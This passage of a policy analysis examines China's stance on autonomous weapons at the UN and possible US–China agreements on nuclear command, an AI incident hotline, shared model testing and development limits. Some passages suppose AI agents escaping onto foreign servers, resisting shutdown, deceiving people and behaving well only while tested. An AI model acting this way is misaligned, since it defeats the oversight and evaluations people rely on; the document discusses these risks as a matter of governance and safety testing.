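The Pentagon's definition is much broader. It covers any weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator intervention, so it includes the swarm, and the loitering munition if it chooses which radar to attack. The comparison is a little unfair to China, because the Pentagon uses its definition to decide which weapons need extra review, not which to ban, and a government can more easily accept a broad definition for that purpose.

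### Acceptable and unacceptable weapons

In an August 2022 working paper, China used the same five characteristics to describe "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it wanted to prohibit. It added a class of "acceptable" ones. These may be highly autonomous, but they must remain under human control and comply with the laws of war, and people must be able to suspend them at any time.

The loitering munition is acceptable by this standard if its operator uses it lawfully. The swarm is neither acceptable nor unacceptable, because it lacks two of the five characteristics of an unacceptable weapon but cannot be suspended while the enemy is jamming.

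How a treaty treats weapons in this gap matters more than either definition. If it banned every weapon that was not acceptable, no army could lawfully send a lethal swarm beyond radio contact, and China's proposal would be one of the stricter ones. A ban on only the unacceptable weapons would let armies carry on much as they do now.

Later Chinese statements sound closer to the strict version. Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026) reports that Shen, speaking in June, wanted all relevant weapon systems to remain under human control at all times. Taken literally, that would rule out the swarm, but only if the swarm counts as "relevant". China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs used the same word in an October 2024 statement, as did the defence ministry's spokesman in Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications*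 (2026), but neither they nor Shen explained which weapons it covers.

### Intelligentized weapons and autonomous weapons

Kania found that Chinese strategists and engineers write about "AI weapons" (人工智能武器) or "intelligentized weapons" (智能化武器) more often than about "autonomous weapons" (自主武器), and she thinks the difference may be significant. In 2011, the PLA's official dictionary defined an AI weapon as one that uses AI to "pursue, distinguish, and destroy enemy targets automatically".

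"Intelligentized" describes how well a weapon perceives and decides, while "autonomous" describes whether a person takes part. A missile that uses a neural network to recognise ships is intelligentized, but it isn't autonomous if an officer assigns it a particular ship. A landmine is autonomous because it needs no person, but it has no intelligence.

An AI weapon, as the PLA's dictionary defines it, could hardly ever fall under China's proposed ban, because it distinguishes its targets. To meet the CCW definition, a weapon has to attack regardless of target. The PLA could therefore fill its arsenal with AI weapons without contradicting the campaign by China's diplomats against autonomous ones.

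Autonomy can also depend on how an officer chooses to use a weapon. Kania quotes a senior designer at one of China's state missile makers who expected commanders to control future cruise missiles in real time, give them new tasks in flight, or fire and forget them. This is a problem for any treaty on autonomous weapons, even if its members are sincere, because an inspector examining such a missile could not tell which option an officer would choose.

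### Summits and declarations

Outside the CCW, China has joined few statements on military AI. In December 2023 it abstained when the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons, Resolution 78/241, by 152 votes to 4. In the resolution, the Assembly stressed that the problem was urgent and asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. The United States voted for it and Russia against. China's abstention was surprising, since the text was mild and China had called for a ban five years earlier.

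In February 2023, China endorsed the "call to action" of the first summit on responsible military AI, in The Hague. The document committed countries to very little. China opted out of the more detailed "blueprint" that about 60 countries endorsed in Seoul in September 2024. In February 2026, China and the United States both opted out of a joint declaration at the third summit, in Spain. *Silver Tongued* (Ellis, 2026), a master's thesis from a Taiwanese university, cites Reuters reports of both refusals.

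China agreed with some of what was in the documents it refused to endorse. The Seoul blueprint called for human control over the use of nuclear weapons, and Xi affirmed much the same principle with Biden two months later. China may have refused because the texts had become more specific since the Hague meeting. Its diplomats also prefer UN bodies in which every country takes part, but that may be a weaker explanation, since China endorsed the Hague text and that was not a UN meeting either.

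China has also stayed out of the political declaration on responsible military AI that the United States launched at the Hague summit. Its non-binding measures include making sure armies can disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. China itself worries about weapons that nobody can stop, so it probably objected less to the content than to signing a text written in Washington.

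### The decision of November 2026

The CCW works by consensus, so any of its 128 member states can block a decision. Its expert group on autonomous weapons nevertheless agreed on a report in early September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings spread over three years. The group's Dutch chairman, Robert in den Bosch, said the report describes what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon, requires human control and judgement, and covers ways to reduce risk and assign responsibility. His remarks come from a United Nations transcript made by speech recognition.

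China joined this consensus, so it has accepted a common description of these weapons, at least as a basis for further talks. But Austria complained that a few delegations had forced last-minute changes and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Austria did not name the delegations, so they may or may not have included China.

A meeting to prepare for the November review conference followed within days. China supported new rules on emerging technologies, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* (2026), also a machine transcript. In a short statement at a later session, its delegate asked for a "mutually acceptable mandate" for the next stage. Russia welcomed the report too, but saw no convincing argument for new prohibitions and wanted each state to decide for itself how to exercise human control.

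In a paper of 4 November, the United States proposed five more years of expert work towards a nonbinding instrument, according to *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026). It argued that existing law already applies, that governments can update voluntary rules faster than a treaty, and that autonomous functions can make weapons safer for civilians.

| | China | United States | Russia |
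|---|---|---|---|
| Does the world need new rules? | Yes | Voluntary ones | No new prohibitions |
| Should they be binding? | Yes, "when the conditions are mature" | No | No |
| What should the expert group do next? | Work under a mandate acceptable to all | Five years on a nonbinding instrument | Continue as a forum for discussion |

In an October 2025 statement to a UN General Assembly committee, China said it wanted governments to agree on definition and scope before negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons.

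On 21 November the conference told the expert group to draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, but its members put off deciding whether it will be binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, prevented a mandate to negotiate a treaty, although campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also names those two countries as opponents. Neither report describes what China argued that week, so the September speeches remain the best guide to its position.

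On paper, this makes China the most constructive of the three, but supporting a treaty carries little risk when the other two are sure to block it. Even if China privately shared the American view, it could have said the same thing in September and let Washington take the blame.

The result was still better than some had expected. Robin Geiss, head of the UN's disarmament research institute, had said on 30 June that a global convention on military AI was unrealistic in the current climate (Yang, 2026, *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall*). At the same event, Zhou Bo, a retired PLA colonel, wanted China and the United States to lead the rule-making, which fits poorly with his government's insistence on universal participation.

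According to Sputnik, a Russian state news agency, the Swiss president of the November conference said the new work would establish which weapons international law prohibits and which it permits subject to regulation. China drew a similar distinction in 2022, so the negotiators may well adopt China's structure. The dispute would then be about weapons like the swarm.

### Real concern or a convenient definition

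China's narrow ban may reflect a real fear of losing control of weapons. Two of the five characteristics, the lack of any means of termination and the ability to evolve beyond human expectations, describe a weapon that its owners can't control. Chinese regulators now warn about much the same behaviour in civilian AI. A government could sincerely want to ban uncontrollable weapons while seeing nothing wrong with a swarm that hits only tanks. Many Chinese citizens seem to think similarly, since they reject killing by machines in principle but approve of particular systems.

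Kania, less charitably, thinks the definition let China appear to support the campaign for a ban while it kept developing a wide range of autonomous weapons. She connects this with "legal warfare" (法律战), the use of law to constrain and discredit opponents while avoiding its limits oneself. Exports give her view some support. In October 2019 Chinese diplomats said a binding instrument was needed to prevent "automated killing by machines". The next month the American defence secretary, Mark Esper, said that Chinese manufacturers were selling drones to the Middle East and advertising them as fully autonomous. His claim needs checking because he represented a rival government, and the advertisements may have exaggerated what the drones could do.

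A ban based on China's definition would cover no real weapon, Chinese or American, so it would not restrain China's rivals. At most it would discredit the United States, and only if Washington refused to sign. China's other demands are better suited to constraining the United States. In 2021 its arms control ambassador, Li Song, asked great powers in particular to show restraint and opposed using AI to seek "absolute military superiority", the South China Morning Post reported. The United States would have to give up more under such a rule because it is the stronger power.

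Ellis coded 31 documents line by line, 15 written for international audiences and 16 for domestic ones, and concluded that China deliberately tailors its language to each audience as a hedging strategy. The difference between the two sets is probably real, but it doesn't prove a deliberate strategy. In China as elsewhere, diplomats write about restraint and officers write about winning, which could produce the same contrast without any coordination.

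China became less eager for a binding treaty just as autonomous weapons became more useful, as one would expect if it wanted to keep its options open. In 2019 it called a binding instrument "necessary", but by October 2025 it said one had to wait for mature conditions. China's *Working paper* (2025) for the CCW, dated a month later, does not ask for a binding instrument. In it, China promises to support the expert group's discussions and asks for a balance between "legitimate military security needs" and humanitarian concerns. Russia asks for a very similar balance. Much of the paper is about China's help with clearing landmines.

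On balance, the record fits a government that dislikes the idea of uncontrollable weapons but will not give up a useful weapon to prevent them. The drafting in 2027 and 2028 could show whether this is right, whereas more speeches about human control would be compatible with both explanations. If China is mainly worried about loss of control, it should accept a rule that bans any weapon its operators cannot stop, even if the weapon recognises its targets and never learns. Such a rule would constrain the PLA, which has asked companies for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once and may want to use such groups under jamming, when operators might be unable to stop them. If China insists that a weapon must have all five characteristics before it is banned, the sceptics are probably right.

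China's motive for demanding that the definition be settled first will also be easier to judge. Before September 2026, it could fairly argue that governments did not agree on what they were regulating. It has now accepted a common description, so if it reopens the question next year, delay will be the more likely motive.

A published PLA regulation requiring a working recall function, or an export rule barring companies from selling drones without one, would be good evidence of real concern, because China could adopt either without waiting for Washington or Moscow. In 2020 Kania knew of no Chinese equivalent of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. The most revealing test would be whether China agreed to be bound by the treaty once no other country was going to block it, either because the United States and Russia had dropped their objections or because the treaty's supporters had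 taken it to the General Assembly, where no country has a veto.

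## Prospects for Chinese–American agreements on nuclear command and loss of control

China made its clearest promise about military AI to the United States alone. In November 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden affirmed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In 2026 Xi and Donald Trump added a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. They may also have made a broader promise about military AI, but only the American side has described it.

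### What the 2024 statement leaves out

The statement isn't a treaty. It has no penalties and no procedure for checking compliance, and a later leader of either country can ignore it. It also required little change from either military, since there was no public sign that either planned to let a computer launch nuclear weapons by itself.

MIRI summarizes the statement as an agreement that AI should not control nuclear weapons, which is slightly too broad. The statement covers the decision to use the weapons, but not the AI systems that might inform that decision. For example, a warning system could wrongly report that 40 missiles will land in nine minutes and recommend immediate retaliation. If the leader believed it and ordered a strike, a software error would have started a nuclear war without breaking the agreement, because a human made the decision.

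The statement also doesn't address the dangers that Chinese strategists write about most, such as AI that finds China's missile launchers. Its main value is political. A PLA officer who proposed an automatic launch system would now have to contradict Xi, and diplomats who want more detailed rules can build on a sentence that a leader of each country has approved.

### The three summits of 2026

At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, China and the United States agreed to start a new round of talks on AI safety, according to Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. On 20 September, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York. Both men manage economic policy and have no military command. Their teams discussed AI during consultations on trade, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related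 issues* (2026). Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, report a proposal for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security.

Xi's state visit to Washington ended five days later. Both governments then announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, which would next meet by November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which barely differ except in their name for the technology. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, both sides had agreed to use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". China kept writing "AI", and its foreign ministry said only that it respected the American choice, according to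 Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026). The name matters little, but the two governments were already giving different accounts of what they had agreed.

A more serious difference appeared after the leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent told CNBC the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that neither side should launch a major operation without a human. In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says that the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control, but the account does not mention military AI.

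| | Biden and Xi, 2024 | Trump and Xi, according to Bessent | Trump and Xi, according to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Decisions to use nuclear weapons | Military decisions, especially "major" operations | AI in general |
| What humans must do | Control the decision | Be involved | Keep AI under control |
| Who announced it | Both governments | The United States | China |

Bessent's version covers far more than the 2024 statement but requires less of the human. An officer who launches a swarm and then loses contact with it would still count as "involved". Nobody has defined a major operation. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, also notes that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

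Xi may have made the promise privately and preferred not to publish it. Or Bessent may have given a military meaning to Xi's general sentence about human control, which resembles what Xi said in Shanghai in July. Until Beijing repeats the military part, it is safer to treat that part as an American description of the meeting. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, which would be a good occasion to put any such promise in writing. There seems to be no public report that the AI dialogue met separately in November.

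### MIRI's case for optimism

MIRI's memo of July 2026 collects Chinese statements that suggest Beijing wants international rules. In January 2025 Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum in Davos that "reckless competition" between countries would produce a "gray rhino", an obvious and severe danger that people ignore. Six months later, Premier Li Qiang asked for a global framework with broad consensus as soon as possible. China had also joined the United States and other countries in signing the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, which says that international cooperation is the best way to address many of AI's risks.

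The memo quotes the president, the premier, a vice-premier and the UN ambassador saying similar things over several years, so the message is clearly policy. But the officials ask for frameworks, consensus and UN institutions, and they don't name anything that China would stop doing. Of the people MIRI quotes, only the scientist Zeng Yi asked developers to pause, by signing an open letter. The memo is therefore good evidence that China would come to talks, as it since has, but weaker evidence that it would agree to limits in them.

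Specialists in both countries are also working on narrower steps. Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* (September 2026) gives an American and a Chinese perspective on steps the two governments could take on acceptable uses of AI in national security.

### Rules for the machines around a nuclear decision

The party's insistence on control favours a stronger nuclear agreement. In *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition*, his testimony to an American congressional commission, Stokes (2024) expected China to hesitate before using AI for strategic or political decisions. He thought the technology was too immature, and noted that Chinese leaders want tight political control of nuclear weapons. The first reason has weakened as AI has improved, but the leaders' desire for control has not.

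A stronger agreement could cover the warning as well as the launch order. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI system assesses its sensors once a minute and raises a false alarm one time in a million. A year has 525,600 minutes, so the system produces

525,600 ÷ 1,000,000 ≈ 0.5 false alarms a year

Both countries could promise not to act on an alarm until a second system confirms it. A confirmed false alarm would occur about once in 19 years if the second system repeated one in ten of the first system's false alarms, but about once in two million years if the two systems' errors were unrelated. Systems trained on the same simulated attacks would probably share many errors, so the rule should require different sensors and different training data.

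The PLA would be reluctant to explain how its warning system works, because an attacker could use that information to decide what to blind. China has more reason to worry about this than the United States does, because its arsenal is smaller. Chinese strategists would also notice that such a rule leaves the United States free to use AI to search for Chinese launchers.

Verifying compliance would be hard because inspectors could not be sure that the software they were shown was the software in use. The two sides could still exchange written procedures, or let foreign officers watch an exercise in which the staff on duty receive a false alarm and have to reject it. These visits would prove little about what either side would do in wartime. But secret cheating would also bring little benefit, because an automatic launch system deters an enemy only if the enemy knows about it, and it endangers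 the country that has it. A leader who wanted to be certain of retaliation after his own death might still want one.

### A hotline for escaped agents and stray drones

The incident channel already has official approval, and it would clearly be useful to China, whose minister of state security fears that advanced American models could damage Chinese infrastructure. Suppose an American company discovered that one of its agents had escaped and copied itself onto a Chinese power company's servers. If Washington sent a warning and a way to recognise the agent within an hour, Chinese engineers could isolate it. Without the warning, they would find an American program inside their power grid and might reasonably conclude that the United States was attacking.

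But a government caught spying would also say that its AI agent had escaped. Beijing could more easily believe a warning that came before Chinese engineers found the agent and that gave enough detail to remove it. China also has reasons not to send its own warnings. A report about a Chinese model would embarrass its developer and might reveal a weakness that American agencies could exploit.

Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would qualify for the channel, and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that public statements do not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. A simple threshold would be to require an alert whenever an agent has entered a computer in the other country without permission. This would miss incidents inside a laboratory, but the other country could partly check compliance by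 noting when it found an intruder and had received no warning.

Bessent has described the channel as a way to report incidents involving AI models, a description that may not cover drones. Responding to a collision between two drones near Taiwan would require officers who are on duty day and night and can order their own aircraft to withdraw. The economic officials who negotiated the channel can't give that order. Beijing has also left military calls unanswered during past crises. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis happens. A weekly test call would help create that habit and would quickly show if one side had stopped answering.

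### Testing each other's models

Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two governments to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Chinese regulators want better tests too, and they worry about models that resist shutdown. China's AI safety institute, CnAISDA, could work with American testers. One of its leaders, the computer scientist Andrew Yao, has warned that sufficiently intelligent models will deceive people, as MIRI records.

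Beijing would suspect that safety talks are a way to gather intelligence. It has some reason to, since Chow reports that former American officials recommend the talks partly for insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Sharing safety tests can also be dangerous. A detailed test of whether a model can break into a power grid would help someone build a model that could, whereas a test of whether a model obeys a shutdown command would reveal much less.

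The two countries could start with an open-weight model that both can download. Each would run the same 1,000 shutdown tests on it, and they would then compare results. If Chinese testers counted 12 refusals and American testers counted 90, the difference would probably come from how they ran or scored the tests. They could look for the cause without revealing anything about their secret models. Once their results agreed, each could report scores for its own new models with less risk of misunderstanding.

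Checking those later reports would be easier for Washington than for Beijing, because Americans can test China's open models without asking permission, while the best American models are closed. Amodei has proposed placing outside monitors inside AI companies. China has not, but its standards allow developers to commission third-party safety assessments, according to The Straits Times. Both governments might therefore accept a neutral assessor more readily than each other's inspectors. Under either arrangement, a model may still recognise a test and behave well until it ends.

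### Limiting the pace

An agreement to limit the pace of AI development would be the hardest of these to reach. Chinese regulators now worry that self-improving AI could advance beyond human control, but Chinese commentators treated Amodei's September proposal as a plan to preserve America's lead. American officials have since given them more evidence for that view. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In November Bessent called a technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

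Robin Geiss of the UN's disarmament research institute has suggested a moratorium on crossing critical technical thresholds, which scientists would define. Yang reports that Geiss wanted the United States and China to discuss it. The two governments might agree, for example, that no AI system may train its successor unless people approve each stage. Unlike a speed limit, such a threshold would let a country that was behind keep catching up until it reached the threshold, so it would not preserve the leader's advantage. This should make it more attractive to China than Amodei's plan, and less attractive to Washington, whose companies would probably have to stop first.

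Inspectors could look for large training runs, which need many chips and a lot of electricity. Suppose that a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train and that each uses 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling. The data centre then needs

100,000 × 1.4 kW = 140 megawatts

which is hard to hide. But if better software halves the number of chips needed every year, after three years the same model takes 12,500 chips and 17.5 megawatts, and the site looks much like any other data centre. Inspectors would have to keep lowering the limit, and eventually they would be checking a large number of ordinary businesses.

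American export controls may make it even harder to know how many chips China has. When China buys American chips, the seller knows roughly how many it has. Bessent says that China has ordered few of the H200 chips that Washington still permits, because it is trying to build its own. Nobody outside China can easily count the chips it makes itself. The controls may slow Chinese developers now, but they also remove information that a later agreement would need.

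### The sceptics and cheap talk

Sceptics can point out that none of China's statements has required it to give anything up. Stokes told the commission in 2024 that China's military uses of AI were "still shrouded in secrecy" and that its policy on autonomous weapons was ambiguous enough to let it build them. Two days after the September announcement, a foreign ministry spokesman said China was willing to continue its dialogue with Washington but wanted the UN to be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). China has more support at the UN, which moves slowly.

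Neither government acted in November as if it trusted the other. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Washington had also signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine other countries. Asked about this agreement on 16 November, the Chinese foreign ministry's Mao Ning objected to "closed and exclusive" circles, China News Service reported. Disputes over chips and export controls remained after the summit, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the new restrictions to test the détente. Bessent insisted that competition would not affect the agreement on military AI.

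He could be right even if the two countries distrust each other, because cheap talk is sometimes believable. Game theorists use the term for messages that the sender gives up nothing by sending. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road can believe each other's hand signals, because neither wants to crash. But a card player's opponents have no reason to believe his claim to hold four aces, because he would say the same with a bad hand.

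China and the United States would mostly have reason to believe each other's warnings about an escaped AI agent, since both want to avoid a war that neither chose. A promise to slow AI development is harder to trust, because a country that secretly kept going could gain a large advantage. The sceptics' argument is therefore strong against limits on the pace of development and fairly weak against a hotline for warnings. Nuclear rules and shared testing fall somewhere in between. Neither country gains much from a false alarm or an uncontrollable model, but each could use the talks to learn the other's secrets.

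### Who in Beijing would have to agree

Chinese experts have some influence over what officials say. CnAISDA's leaders include Yao, Zeng and the policy scholar Xue Lan, and MIRI reports that all three have expressed concern that superhuman AI could be deadly. Xi's Shanghai speech resembled TC260's earlier wording, so technical advisers may be able to influence both which risks leaders worry about and how they describe them. Experts have much less influence over whether Beijing accepts an American proposal.

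That would involve several ministries with different interests. He Lifeng negotiated alongside trade talks, the internet regulator oversees the safety frameworks, and the ministry of state security is likely to see an American tester as a spy. Even the foreign ministry may not be in charge. On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked when the AI dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. Mao Ning, the ministry's spokeswoman, told him to ask the department responsible but did not name it, according to Wallstreetcn, though she may only have been avoiding the question.

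An agreement on nuclear warning or drones would also need the Central Military Commission's approval. The commission had only two members left in August, so Xi could overrule any objection there, and a decision might come quickly. Carrying out the agreement would be harder, because the PLA has lost many of the senior officers who could tell negotiators what it can safely disclose and then make their subordinates comply.

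Public opinion has the least influence, though research suggests that it matters in a crisis. In *Powerful Patriots* (2014), Jessica Chen Weiss notes that Beijing allowed nationalist protests after NATO bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999 but prevented them after a Chinese fighter and an American spy plane collided in 2001. She argues that the government uses protests as signals. Allowing them shows foreigners that backing down would hurt the government at home, and stopping them shows that it wants to settle the dispute. On this account, the public can limit what leaders do, but leaders have considerable control over when it can do so.

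Weiss and Dafoe ran survey experiments in China for *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (2019). Respondents disapproved more of a government that did nothing after explicitly threatening force, but they approved of vague threats even when the government didn't act on them. A government that wanted to calm a drone incident could therefore use tough rhetoric as long as it avoided explicit threats of force.

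Neither study is about AI, and a technical agreement on testing would probably attract much less public attention than a collision. Nothing in the surveys suggests that such an agreement would be unpopular. The students Corvino and Li surveyed mostly seemed to favour cooperation, but the government seemed to favour it too, so their answers can't show whether the public would support an agreement that the government opposed.
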